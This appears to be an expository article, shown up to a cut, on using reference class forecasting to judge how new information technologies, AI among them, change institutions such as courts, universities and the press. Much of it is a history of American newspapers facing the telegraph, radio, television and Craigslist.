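# Reference class forecasting of institutional disruption by new information technologies

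## The method and what is being forecast

Reference class forecasting is a way of predicting how something will turn out from how similar things turned out before. Governments use it mainly to estimate what railways and roads will cost. The same reasoning applies, more roughly, to the historical question of how fast and how deeply a new information technology changes established institutions. Six technologies (printing, the telegraph, radio, television, the internet and social media) have left a record long enough to study, and four institutions (the press, universities, courts and legislatures) have encountered nearly all of them. The record matters now because people want to know how artificial intelligence will change the same four institutions.

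Television's effect on American courts is a convenient first example. Commercial broadcasting began in the United States in 1941. In 1962 a Texas judge allowed live cameras into a pre-trial hearing of Billie Sol Estes, a businessman charged with swindling, and three years later the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the coverage had denied him a fair trial. In 1981, in Chandler v. Florida, the Court let states admit cameras. State courts now commonly do so under conditions, while federal criminal trials still exclude them. Over four decades, television changed some courtroom rules, but judges and juries went on deciding cases much as before.

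Judging whether an outcome is usual takes more than one example. It takes a base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred among comparable past cases. People can make very confident claims about AI without one. The law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" in *How AI Destroys Institutions*. They argue from the properties of the technology, saying that AI erodes expertise, short-circuits decisions and isolates the people whose dealings with one another keep an institution going. The opposite view, that institutions will absorb AI as the courts absorbed television, also needs a count of past cases to support it.

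### The outside view and the inside view

In *Intuitive Prediction*, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished two kinds of information a forecaster can use. A publisher forecasting sales of a new novel, for example, can use what it knows about the author, style and plot, or how novels of that type usually sell. A forecast takes the inside view if it starts from the details and causes of the case at hand, and the outside view if it starts from the outcomes of similar past cases (the reference class).

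People rely heavily on the inside view, and it predictably makes their plans too optimistic. A building is finished on time only if the materials arrive, workers don't strike and the weather holds. Planners discount each mishap because it is unlikely, but the chance that at least one occurs can be high. With ten independent hazards that each have a 10% chance of occurring, the chance of avoiding all of them is only 35%. Someone who looks up how long similar buildings usually take doesn't need to identify the hazards.

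*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) recounts the best-known illustration, which comes from Kahneman's own experience. In 1976 he was working with a team in Israel on a high-school course in judgment and decision making. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how many more months they needed to finish a draft for the Ministry of Education. The answers, including his own, ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked a specialist in curriculum development to recall other teams that had built a course from nothing, and to say how long they had taken to finish from the same stage. The specialist replied that about 40% had given up. Of the rest, he could recall none that had finished in under seven years or taken more than ten. He thought the present team was slightly below average and could not name anything in its favour.

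The same man already knew all of this when he wrote down his estimate minutes earlier. The team heard the figures, did not dispute them and carried on. The work took another eight years, and schools made little or no use of the result.

The story is weak evidence because it covers one project, the base rate came from one man's recollection, and it became famous because the outside view proved right. But controlled studies have had similar results. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) describes an experiment in which students predicted when they would finish their honours theses. They took 55 days on average, 22 more than they had predicted, and 70% of them overran their predictions.

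The outside view need not discard what is particular to a case. Kahneman and Tversky proposed a correction that mixes the two views according to how predictable the outcome is:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between past predictions of this kind and what happened. Suppose a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, books of its type average 4,000, and the publisher can pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time. Kahneman and Tversky turn that 80% into a rough ρ of 0.6 (twice 0.8, minus 1), which gives a forecast of 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies. If ρ were zero, the publisher should predict 4,000 for every book, however good it looks. As ρ rises, the range of uncertainty shrinks much more slowly than people expect. The range for a single case is √(1 − ρ²) times as wide as the range for the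 class, so a ρ of 0.4 narrows it by only 8%.

One objection is that such a forecast will almost never predict an exceptional outcome. Kahneman and Tversky accepted this, but replied that a fallible forecaster who tries to catch the rare exceptions will also mistake many ordinary cases for exceptions. Their reply is good where ordinary cases are common and both kinds of mistake are about equally harmful. It is weaker where missing one extreme outcome would do more harm than many false alarms, and people who fear for courts and universities would say this is true of those institutions.

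A second difference between building plans and predictions about institutions is the direction of their errors. Planners tend to be too optimistic, so the forecaster knows which way to correct. People who predict what a technology will do to an institution may overestimate or underestimate the damage, and the forecaster can learn which error is more common only from the history of such predictions.

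### Three steps, and why they suit railways

The planning scholar Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, turned the outside view into a procedure with three steps.

1. Choose a reference class of past cases, broad enough to yield statistics and narrow enough to be comparable with the new case.
2. Establish the distribution of outcomes in that class.
3. Place the new case in the distribution.

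The reference class for British road schemes consisted of 172 completed projects. Two-fifths of them overran their budgets by no more than 10%, and four-fifths by no more than 32%. A planner who wants an 80% chance of staying within budget therefore adds 32% to the estimate, which raises a £100 million estimate to £132 million. A planner who accepts an even chance adds 15%. Rail projects have a worse record, so planners add 57% for an 80% chance and 40% for an even chance.

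In an early use, the procedure moved a cost forecast in the right direction but still left it far too low. In 2004 the engineering firm Ove Arup reviewed the plan for a second tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters put its total cost at about £320 million, on a base estimate of £255 million. Applying the rail figures to that base, Arup arrived at £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance, and warned that both were probably low because the plan was at such an early stage. The line that opened in 2014 followed much the same route and cost £835.7 million on a public inquiry's best estimate, according to Railway Gazette's *Edinburgh tram*. Inflation explains part of the gap, but far from all of it.

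Rail and road projects suit the method because there are many of them and each one ends, leaving a budget and a final bill. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors describe a study of 44 urban railways whose costs overran by 45% on average. In *Forecast Errors and Welfare Conclusions Based on the Flyvbjerg Database*, Välilä (2024) describes Flyvbjerg's collection of project records as the largest source of data on how major investment projects perform.

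Nobody has such a record for institutions. There are about two dozen cases, none has a final cost figure, and a historian has to judge how much each institution changed. Flyvbjerg concedes that the outside view may fail to predict unprecedented outcomes, and that a good reference class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies. A later section on the cases that resemble AI covers the dispute over how to choose a reference class for AI.

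Kahneman and Tversky suggested changing the unit of measurement as one way to deal with a shortage of similar cases. For example, the percentages by which two very different products exceeded their development budgets are easier to compare than their development costs. Similarly, a common scale of institutional change lets us compare how much the printing press and television each altered the courts, even though we can't measure the technologies themselves against each other.

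### Structured analogies

When cases are few, forecasters rely on analogies and usually stop at the first one that supports what they already think. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, tested whether a fixed procedure would do better. An administrator briefly describes the situation, lists possible outcomes, and recruits experts. Each expert lists as many similar past situations as possible, rates each from 0 to 10 for similarity, and matches each to an outcome on the list. The administrator, rather than the experts, then makes the forecast by taking the outcome of the highest-rated analogy.

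The test used eight real conflicts, most of them disguised so that the experts would not recognise them. The conflicts included a hostile takeover, a nurses' pay dispute, a sit-in by artists and a quarrel between two countries over river water.

| Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 28% |
| Experts using unaided judgment (106 forecasts) | 32% |
| Structured analogies (97 forecasts) | 46% |
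| Structured analogies, from experts with two or more analogies and direct experience of the closest (23 forecasts) | 60% |

The method beat unaided judgment in seven of the eight conflicts, all but the nurses' dispute. Results ranged from 8% correct for the takeover to 92% for the water dispute. The 60% figure, which gets the most attention, rests on the least evidence, 23 forecasts across eight conflicts. Green and Armstrong also did not assign experts to the two methods at random, so those who could think of analogies may have known more to begin with.

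Some of the smaller findings apply to historical forecasting. Experts who knew their closest analogy firsthand or through someone close to them made forecasts that were 49% correct, against 37% for those who relied on other people's accounts. Everyone who uses the printing press as an analogy is in the second group. In 22 cases, an expert's prediction contradicted the analogies they had just listed. Those predictions were right 25% of the time, while the mechanical rule, applied to the same lists, was right 45% of the time. This is a reason to set the rules for a historical forecast before looking at the answer.

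When Green and Armstrong pooled all 210 analogies instead of using each expert's closest one, accuracy fell from 46% to about 40%, which is awkward for reference class forecasting. The study covered only eight conflicts, so it can't prove that one close analogy predicts better than many distant ones, but it is evidence against averaging over every available case.

In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) studied forecasts of the results of 100 research projects. The average forecast predicted the results fairly well, but experts in the relevant field were no more accurate than other forecasters, and more confident forecasters tended to be less accurate. A law professor's certainty about the future of the courts therefore deserves no special weight unless the professor has a record of accurate predictions.

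### Institutions, cases and a scale of depth

The economist Douglass North, in his Nobel lecture, defined institutions as "the humanly devised constraints that structure human interaction", and included unwritten norms as well as laws. A narrower definition works better for counting: an institution is a lasting set of roles, rules and purposes, such as the courts, as distinct from one organisation within it, such as a single court. Hartzog and Silbey use a slightly different division, treating law as the institution and courts as some of its organisations. Under either definition, the closure of one newspaper does not count as the end of the press.

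Each case pairs one technology with one institution, such as television and the courts or radio and the universities. The five-level depth scale measures how far the institution changed.

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No lasting change | The telegraph and universities: teaching, examinations and degrees went on as before |
| 1 | New tools, same procedures | Radio and universities: American universities ran stations and broadcast lectures, and awarded degrees in the old way |
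| 2 | Changed procedures or rules | Television and courts: states wrote rules on when cameras may film a trial |
| 3 | A main function, source of income or large share of power gained or lost | The internet and the press: newspapers lost most of their classified advertising |
| 4 | Most organisations of the kind closed, or their role taken over | Printing and the commercial copying of books by hand: printers took over nearly all the work |

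The example at level 4 comes from outside the four institutions, which points to survivorship bias in the whole exercise. People think to study the press, universities, courts and legislatures because all four still exist. Leaving out the institutions that vanished makes level 4 look rarer than it was.

Each case also has a direction (strengthened, weakened or mixed), because a deep change can help or harm an institution. The telegraph and the internet both changed newspapers deeply, but the telegraph helped them by bringing same-day news from distant cities, while the internet harmed them by taking away their small ads. Television's effect on the courts was mixed because cameras opened trials to the public but also put pressure on witnesses and defendants.

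The levels are ranks, not quantities. The step from 3 to 4 is far larger than the step from 0 to 1, so an average level would mean little. The share of cases that reached a given level is more useful. On this scale, Hartzog and Silbey's "death sentence" is a forecast of level 4 in the weakened direction, and the claim that institutions will absorb AI amounts to a forecast of level 1 or 2. Neither side usually gives a date.

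### The coding rule

The response lag is a separate measure of speed. It is the number of years from a technology's first commercial use to the first change of level 2 or more in an institution. A technology that went on sale in 1900 and first forced a change of procedure in 1925 has a response lag of 25 years.

Each case gets two levels of disruption, one for 14 years after first commercial use and one for today, to capture both speed and depth. A later section forecasts AI's level at the end of 2036, about 14 years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the fair comparison is with older technologies at the same age. For American television, the first level is for 1955, ten years before the Supreme Court decided Estes v. Texas.

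The starting date is debatable. Hartzog and Silbey count facial recognition and automated content moderation as AI, and companies were selling both well before 2022. With an earlier start, more of AI's 14 years would already have passed, and its effects so far would be spread over a longer period. ChatGPT's release is the better starting point for the four institutions because it gave students, reporters, lawyers and legislators access to AI at the same time.

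The second reading has a different weakness, which is that printing has had more than five and a half centuries to affect universities and social media has had less than three decades. A low level for social media today may only mean that it has not yet had its full effect. Present-day levels therefore give a fair idea of how deep change can eventually go, but they are a poor way to rank the technologies.

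Pairing six technologies with four institutions gives 24 cases, of which 23 are usable. These cases are not independent, because each technology appears in several of them. If a technology that disrupts one institution tends to disrupt the others too, the effective number of cases (the number of independent cases that would carry as much information) is much closer to six than to 23.

The one unusable case is the effect of printing on the press. The first printed newspapers appeared in German-speaking Europe in the early seventeenth century, about 150 years after Gutenberg, so printing had no newspaper press to disrupt. Printing made the press possible, and a scale that measures change in existing institutions has no level for the creation of a new one.

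## How fast each technology spread

A new technology cannot change a court or a newspaper until somebody uses it, so how fast it spreads limits how soon institutional change can begin. The usual measure is the adoption lag, the number of years from a technology's first commercial use to its use by a stated share of its potential users. The lag depends on the choice of starting date, population and share, and those choices explain much of the acceleration shown in popular charts of adoption.

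Economists usually describe the spread of a technology with an S-shaped curve. Zvi Griliches fitted one in 1957 to the share of Midwestern corn land that farmers planted with hybrid seed. A few farmers tried the seed early, most followed within a short period, and the last held out for years. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, set out the standard form, which in simpler notation is:

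share using the technology at time t = c / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here c is the ceiling, b is the speed, and a fixes the curve's position in time. Adoption is fastest when the share reaches half the ceiling, which is one reason to measure the lag to the halfway point. The ceiling can be far below 100%. Hardly any household ever had its own telegraph line, so household adoption stayed near zero even though newspapers, railways and governments came to depend on the telegraph.

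### Presses and book prices

The economist Jeremiah Dittmar measured the spread of the printing press by counting cities, because nobody surveyed households in the fifteenth century. *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar 2011) dates the first press, at Mainz, to between 1446 and 1450. By 1500, printers had set up in 205 of more than 1,000 historic European cities, or about a fifth.

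Secrecy slowed the spread of printing presses more than law did. Casting metal type required a particular alloy and process, which printers kept secret, and the first known published blueprint appeared only in 1540. Most early master printers were Germans who had trained with Gutenberg's circle or its former apprentices, so cities near Mainz tended to get presses first. Guild rules did not cover printing, and Dittmar reports that scribes, princes and the Church did not resist it.

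A press in one city did little for readers in another, because books were heavy and damp spoiled them. In the late 1500s, a journey of about 360 km added 20% to a book's price. Carrying and insuring 21 books from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost as much as a skilled craftsman earned in 30 days. Language also limited readership, since 72% of books printed before 1500 were in Latin.

Book prices fell more gradually than presses spread. Dittmar and the data scientist Skipper Seabold, writing for the LSE Business Review, found that prices fell by 2.4% a year for more than a century after Gutenberg, or by 1.7% a year after adjusting for content, format and illustrations. Over 100 years, those rates compound to falls of about 91% and 82%. When another printing firm entered a city, book prices there dropped by a quarter. A city may therefore have had a press for decades before most of its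 literate residents could afford many books.

### Two centuries of adoption across countries

The largest body of evidence on adoption lags compares countries. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and estimated that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. An earlier draft with fuller tables (Comin and Hobijn 2008) gives a mean of 47 years and a median of 35.

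Historical records often begin long after a technology reached a country, so the two economists inferred the date of arrival from the shape of later growth. Use of a technology rises steeply at first and then more slowly, which their equation represents with the term ln(t − T), where t is the current year and T is the year of adoption. When a country has had the technology for ten years, t − T grows by 10% a year, but after forty years it grows by only 2.5%. If two countries are otherwise alike, the one where use is still rising steeply must have started later. The equation also accounts for national income and for a steady trend, which they estimated from American data and applied to every country. They estimated that steam and motor ships reached Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959.

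The method often fails. Of the 1,278 country-technology pairs with enough data, 836 gave usable estimates, and nearly a third gave dates more than ten years before the technology was invented. Some of the usable estimates are also odd. The one for the American telegraph implies adoption in about 1870, nine years after a line had connected the two coasts. The averages are more trustworthy than the date for any one country.

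Lags depended more on the technology than on the country. Differences between technologies explained 54% of the variation, while differences between countries explained 18%. Newer technologies also had shorter lags. The average was 56 years for the telegraph, dated from 1835, and 8 years for the internet, dated from 1983. Across all 15 technologies, an invention that came ten years later had a lag 4.3 years shorter, and this acceleration began well before computers. Comin and Hobijn acknowledge that the trend cannot stay linear. Starting from the internet's 8 years, the lag would reach zero for technologies invented in about 2002.

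Fink and colleagues extended the work to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average adoption lag of 41 years. The lag was 51 years for the telegraph, 6 for the internet and 2 for fourth-generation mobile networks. In their estimates, the lag shrinks by about 1.1% with each later year of invention, so it never reaches zero. Their trend implies a typical lag of about eight years for a technology invented in 2022. ChatGPT was available in most countries within months because the networks and devices it needed were already in place.

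### From radio to social media in American homes

Neither study covers radio or television, and both measure how long a country took to start using a technology, rather than how long it took for half its people to use it. The United States has the best records of the latter.

The Pittsburgh station KDKA began regular broadcasting in November 1920. The 1930 census found radios in 40% of American homes, and the 1940 census found them in 83%. Ownership probably passed half in 1931. Commercial television began in 1941, and Nielsen, an audience-measurement company, estimated that 56% of households had a television in 1954. Companies began selling internet access to the American public in 1989, and a Census Bureau survey found half of households online in 2001. SixDegrees, an early social network, opened in 1997, and Pew Research Center surveys found that half of American adults were using social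 media by 2011.

Those lags are about 11, 13, 12 and 14 years, so the time it took to get from first sale to half of Americans hardly changed over seven decades. Charts of adoption commonly show it speeding up instead. GlobeChart's *Adoption Curves of Major Technologies*, which names no author, gives television 26 years to reach half of households, the internet 15 and smartphones 8. The 26 years for television must be counted from about 1928, when there were few sets to buy and little to watch.

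The American figures are compatible with the acceleration that Comin and Hobijn found, because a technology can spread at the same pace as its predecessors within its leading market but reach other countries much sooner. Between the telegraph and the internet, the delay before a new technology arrived shortened most in the countries that adopted late.

### How many people use AI

Microsoft publishes a quarterly estimate of the share of the world's working-age population (ages 15 to 64) that uses generative AI. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) put it at 17.8% in the first quarter of 2026. The latest estimate, for the second quarter, is 18.8%, according to a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The figure was 33.0% in the United States, 28.8% across richer countries (the "Global North") and 16.2% across poorer ones.

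A share of 18.8% is roughly one billion people. OpenAI's own count for its products is similar. In July 2026, the company announced that it had more than one billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). That growth was fast but slower than OpenAI had planned, since it had meant to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 (Hess, *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*, 2026).

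Surveys give a higher figure for the United States. Pew found in 2026 that 49% of American adults use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, according to TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). Southern's *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* (2026) reports that 60% in the same research said they read the AI-written summaries above search results. Part of the gap comes from Microsoft's measure, which, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026), covers selected AI websites and apps but leaves out AI features inside other software. One could defend 33%, 49% or 60% as the American share in mid-2026, depending on what counts as use.

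| Technology | Start date | Population counted | Share reached | Lag in years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing | About 1450 | More than 1,000 European cities | About 20% had a press by 1500 | 50 | Dittmar |
| Telegraph | 1835 (invention) | 44 countries | Half by about 1883 | 48 | Comin and Hobijn |
| Radio | 1920 | US households | 40% in 1930, half in about 1931 | 10 to 40%, about 11 to half | US census for 1930; half estimated |
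| Television | 1941 | US households | 56% in 1954 | 13 | Nielsen |
| Internet | 1989 | US households | Half in 2001 | 12 | Census Bureau |
| Social media | 1997 | US adults | Half in 2011 | 14 | Pew Research Center |
| AI | November 2022 | US adults | 49% in mid-2026 | About 3.5 | TechSpot |
| AI | November 2022 | World population aged 15 to 64 | 18.8% in the second quarter of 2026 | About 3.5 | 凤凰网 |

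The rows for printing and the telegraph measure something different from the others, and only the five rows from radio to American AI use can be compared closely. Even among those five, a household counts as online if one member is, so the share of households using a technology tends to be higher than the share of adults. AI's lead over radio, television and the internet is therefore a little larger than it looks.

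How fast AI will spread worldwide is less certain. If the share of the world's working-age population using AI kept rising by one percentage point a quarter, it would reach half in early 2034, a little over 11 years after ChatGPT's release. If it kept rising by 1.5 points a quarter, as it did in the first quarter of 2026, it would reach half in late 2031. Neither date is a forecast, because growth along an S-shaped curve speeds up before it slows, but rapid early growth does not guarantee that AI will soon reach most of the world.

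### How the start date changes the ranking

The ranking of radio and television by speed of adoption can easily reverse. Radio took about 11 years to reach half of American households, and television took 13 years counting from 1941, so radio spread faster by this measure.

But the United States entered the Second World War five months after commercial television began, and the government soon halted the manufacture of sets until 1946. Television took 8 years if we count from 1946, which is faster than radio, but 26 years if we count from 1928, which is more than twice as long as radio took. All three calculations use the same number of homes with a set in 1954 and differ only in the starting date.

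Sources also disagree about how long Facebook took to reach a billion users, which it did in 2012. The BNN Bloomberg report says six years and The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* says eight and a half, both longer than ChatGPT took. The longer figure counts from Facebook's launch in 2004, while the shorter one fits a start in 2006, when the site opened to the general public.

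Changing the population being measured can matter just as much. By 1500, presses had reached only a fifth of Dittmar's cities but 60 of the 100 largest. Printing had therefore passed the halfway mark among the largest cities in under 50 years, but was still far from that point among all towns.

A forecast should rely only on differences that hold for any reasonable choice of start date. The order of radio and television changes with the dates chosen. AI's lead in the United States holds, but it is smaller than the table shows. Counting from 2020, when OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, an earlier language model, AI took about 6 years, compared with 8 for television from 1946 and 7 for social media from Facebook's launch.

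### Trying a technology and relying on it

Adoption figures usually measure how many people own a device or have used a service. Institutions change when people come to rely on the technology, which can happen much later or not at all. For a legislature, the share of people who use chatbots for election information is more relevant than the share who use them at all. Shortly before the 2026 elections, Van Green (2026) found in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* that about half of American adults used chatbots, but only 8% used them for information about the elections.

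People may be growing more reliant on ChatGPT. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use it more often, and for a wider range of tasks, the longer they have had it. The company has an interest in that finding, and its data cover only individual accounts, so they do not measure how much a newsroom or law firm depends on the product.

Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that over two centuries the gap between rich and poor countries narrowed in how soon technologies arrived but widened in how much people used them. Fink and colleagues estimate that once developing economies have a technology, they use it about 53% as intensively as advanced economies do. But by the same measure, they use fourth-generation mobile networks 35% more intensively than advanced economies, perhaps because many people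 there never had a fixed line.

Few people used the telegraph often, but editors soon needed it every day, the opposite of the pattern with chatbots. The number of reporters, students, lawyers and legislators who depend on a technology is therefore more useful for forecasting its effect on institutions than the number of members of the public who have tried it.

### Whether faster adoption speeds up institutions

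The main reason to expect faster institutional change is that new technologies now put pressure on institutions in nearly every country at once. In Comin and Hobijn's data, the fastest tenth of countries had the telegraph within 17 years of its invention, while the slowest tenth waited more than 103. For the internet, the figures were 5 and 11 years, which narrowed the gap from 86 years to 6.

When a technology spreads slowly, many organisations have time to watch what happens to others. Printing reached Rome in the late 1460s and other Italian cities in the 1470s, and Italian professors' pay rose only afterwards. A university far from any press could ignore printing for a generation. Universities did not have that time with ChatGPT, because students in many countries began using it in the same academic year. Organisations also find it harder to wait when their competitors face the same pressure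 and may act first.

Many institutions change on fixed or slow schedules that don't get shorter when the public buys a device sooner. Governments set budgets every year or two, and the Texas legislature meets in regular session only every other year. American senators serve six-year terms, federal judges serve for life, and a professor may teach for more than thirty years. Courts often have to wait for a suitable case, and sixteen years separated the Supreme Court's two rulings on courtroom cameras, Estes and Chandler.

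If a technology takes 12 years to reach half the public and a court system then needs another 10 to change its rules, the response lag is 22 years. If adoption takes only 4 years and the courts still need 10, the lag is 14 years. Adoption is three times as fast, but the lag is only about a third shorter. This example assumes that courts wait until half the public has adopted the technology, but a court can write a rule after a single embarrassing case, long before then.

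*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) proposes a test based on this difference in pace. AI belongs with earlier technologies if labour markets, education and law adapt to it within years, but marks a break from those technologies if it overwhelms these institutions within months. The test is hard to apply without a definition of "overwhelmed". A university can change its rules (level 2 on the depth scale) within weeks by banning or permitting chatbots. Losing a main source of income (level 3) usually takes much longer, because students and governments have to move their money elsewhere.

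In the American figures, radio, television, the internet and social media each took between 11 and 14 years to reach half the population, counting from the start dates in the table. Such small differences in speed can't explain much of the difference in how those technologies affected institutions.

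## What happened to the press

Twentieth-century American newspapers earned money from readers, who paid for the news, and from advertisers, who paid to reach those readers. Shops and manufacturers bought display advertisements, which could fill a whole page. Employers, landlords and people selling cars bought classified advertisements, a few lines of small type under a heading such as "Help wanted". *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers* (Djourelova, Durante and Martin, 2021) reports that American newspapers earned $49 billion from advertising and $11 billion from readers in 2000. Classifieds brought in 40% of the advertising revenue, or about a third of the industry's total revenue.

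Newspapers sold everything in one package, so the profitable parts paid for the rest. Reports from city hall cost a lot to produce and attracted few readers, while a page of job notices cost almost nothing to write. Advertising also kept subscriptions cheap. Suppose printing and delivering a paper costs $200 per household per year, and advertisers will pay $250 to reach that household. The publisher makes money on every subscriber even if the subscription is free, so it has good reason to charge little and gain more readers, though less reason once advertisers pay less.

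Advertising may have made newspapers more independent too. Political parties financed many American papers in the early nineteenth century. Djourelova and her co-authors cite Hamilton and Petrova, who each argue that a growing advertising market was essential to the rise of a non-partisan press later in the century.

### The telegraph and shared reporting

Before the telegraph, small-town editors filled much of their space with items copied from city papers that came by post. During the 1840s the telegraph brought Washington news to families in the Midwest about seven days sooner. Telegraph companies charged by the word, so long dispatches were expensive for a single paper, but sending a dispatch to ten papers cost little more than sending it to one. Ten papers splitting a dispatch that cost $100 to gather and transmit would pay about $10 each. In 1846 several New York papers agreed to share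 the cost of getting news of the war with Mexico. Their arrangement grew into the Associated Press (AP), a wire service owned by its member newspapers.

Shared reporting was a little older than the telegraph, which made the business much faster and larger. According to the media history site Revolutions in Communication, Charles-Louis Havas already ran a news agency in Paris that used carrier pigeons to bring in items from the morning's British papers by 3 p.m. In 1845 his agency became the French telegraph's first user.

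*The Electric Telegraph, News Coverage, and Political Participation* (Wang, 2025) provides the best measurement of the telegraph's effect on American newspapers. Wang mapped the network's growth between 1840 and 1852 and compared changes in places that gained access to telegraphed Washington news with changes over the same years in places that did not. This difference-in-differences design removes the effects of fixed differences between places and of anything that affected all of them at once. Local papers with faster access printed more national political news, including coverage of Congress, the presidency and the dispute over slavery. Voter turnout also rose.

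The change in what the papers printed is hard to explain without the telegraph, though the design can't rule out every other explanation. Telegraph companies built lines first where they expected trade, and those towns might have taken more interest in national affairs anyway.

The telegraph strengthened the press because it lowered the cost of something newspapers already sold and took away none of their customers. It also helped established papers against newcomers, because Associated Press members could keep a local rival out of the service until 1945, when the Supreme Court struck down the rules that allowed this.

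### The press-radio conflict

Radio competed with newspapers for advertisers and to report the news first. American publishers noticed the threat most during the Depression, when their advertising income was falling while the networks' was growing. The publishers could retaliate because the networks had few reporters and depended on the wire services. In April 1933 the AP's members voted to stop supplying the networks. The two main commercial agencies, United Press and the International News Service, also stopped selling to them.

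CBS responded by building its own news service within months. In December 1933 the two sides met at the Biltmore Hotel in New York, and the networks largely gave in. CBS agreed to close its service and NBC agreed not to build one. In return, a new Press-Radio Bureau would supply them with enough copy for two five-minute bulletins a day, to be aired after newspapers had gone on sale. No item could exceed 30 words, and no sponsor could pay for the broadcasts.

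The bureau opened in March 1934, and within about a year the settlement had largely failed. Most independent stations had never accepted it, and a new agency, Transradio Press Service, sold them all the news they wanted. Seeing a competitor take a growing market, United Press and the International News Service began selling news to stations in 1935, including for sponsored programmes. The AP followed a few years later. Publishers had also been buying stations, and owned nearly a third of them by 1940.

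Newspapers kept most of what they had tried to protect. Pew Research Center's *Newspapers Fact Sheet* (2023) puts weekday circulation at 41.1 million in 1940, when more than four-fifths of American homes had a radio, and at 50.9 million in 1946. Publishers did lose the "extra", a special edition rushed out for important news, because radio announcers could always report the news first.

### Television and the evening paper

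Evening papers suffered most from television. They went to press around midday, so by the time people read them after work, television had later news. The trade journal *Editor & Publisher* counted 1,450 evening dailies and 322 morning dailies in 1950. By 2000 it counted 727 evening and 766 morning dailies. Many of the evening papers had moved to the morning, so the total number of dailies fell by only about a sixth.

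Television was one of several causes. Suburban traffic slowed afternoon delivery, and fewer people worked factory shifts that ended at three or four o'clock. Television also fits the timing poorly, since more than half of households had a set by 1954 but the number of evening papers hardly changed until the late 1970s.

Total circulation figures understate the damage. In Pew's series, weekday circulation rose from 53.8 million in 1950 to a peak of 63.3 million in 1984, but the number of American households almost doubled, so the average fell from about 1.2 papers per household to about 0.7. People were giving up their second paper, and then their first, long before they could read news online.

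Newspaper advertising still grew, from $3.2 billion in 1956 to $48.7 billion in 2000, more than doubling after inflation. Television took much of the advertising for national brands, but it could not carry thousands of notices for jobs and used cars, and a local shop rarely needed to reach a whole metropolitan area. Many towns also lost their second daily, so the remaining paper could raise its rates.

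Angelucci and colleagues, whom Djourelova and her co-authors cite, argue that commercial television had already damaged American newspapers financially and led them to cover less local politics. Angelucci and Cagé found that French newspapers charged subscribers less and printed less original journalism after television began to carry advertising in the 1960s and 1970s. Newspapers could evidently lose quality while their circulation and total income still looked healthy.

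### How the internet took the advertising

Newspapers lost classified notices first. They charged by the line for a notice that ran for a few days, reached one city and could not be searched. Craigslist, which Craig Newmark founded in San Francisco in 1995, let most people post online for free. Buyers and sellers attracted each other, so notices could move quickly once a site became popular in a city. Newspapers could cut their rates or open their own websites, but they could not undercut a free service.

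Newspapers lost display advertising more slowly. A department store that wanted to reach a whole city in 1990 had few alternatives to the local paper. Online, it could reach the same people on thousands of sites, or pay Google only when somebody clicked. Newspapers moved their readers online too, but according to The Spokesman-Review, digital advertisements pay a fraction of what printed ones did. In Pew's figures, digital advertising grew from 17% of newspapers' advertising income in 2011 to 48% in 2022, but total advertising income fell so much that the digital portion was about $4.6 or $4.7 billion in both years. Advertising on internet platforms rose from $49.3 billion in 2013 to $160 billion in 2020, according to The Hill's *New data shows newspaper revenues down sharply*.

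Publishers cut staff to match their lower income. Readers were then paying for a thinner paper, some stopped buying it, and the remaining advertisers reached fewer people.

Two groups of economists used Craigslist to isolate the first of these losses. Craigslist carried no news or display advertising, and it opened in different cities in different years, so researchers could compare newspapers before and after it arrived with newspapers elsewhere. Seamans and Zhu (2010), in *Technology Shocks in Multi-Sided Markets*, compared newspapers that employed a classified advertising manager, a sign that they depended on classifieds, with newspapers that did not. In their later estimates, reported in NYU Stern's *New Research Looks at Craigslist's Damaging Blow to Local Newspapers*, classified rates at the dependent newspapers fell by 20.7%, display rates by 3.1% and circulation by 4.4%, while subscription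 prices rose by 3.3%. The rise in subscription prices is to be expected, because a subscriber who brings in less advertising is no longer worth subsidising.

Djourelova, Durante and Martin followed more than 1,500 daily newspapers from 1995 to 2010. About 45% of the papers never faced a local Craigslist site in that time and served as a comparison group. Craigslist reached large, well-connected counties first, which could have biased the comparison, so they controlled for population and the number of internet providers. With those controls, the health of the local paper did not predict when Craigslist arrived.

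After Craigslist entered a county, the average paper there cut about 1.2 (6%) of its jobs listed in an industry yearbook. Papers with a classified manager cut 14%. Editors who covered politics lost their jobs more often than those who covered sport or entertainment. Readership fell, mostly among people interested in news, who did not make up for it by reading news online. Subscription prices did not change significantly, contrary to what Seamans and Zhu had found.

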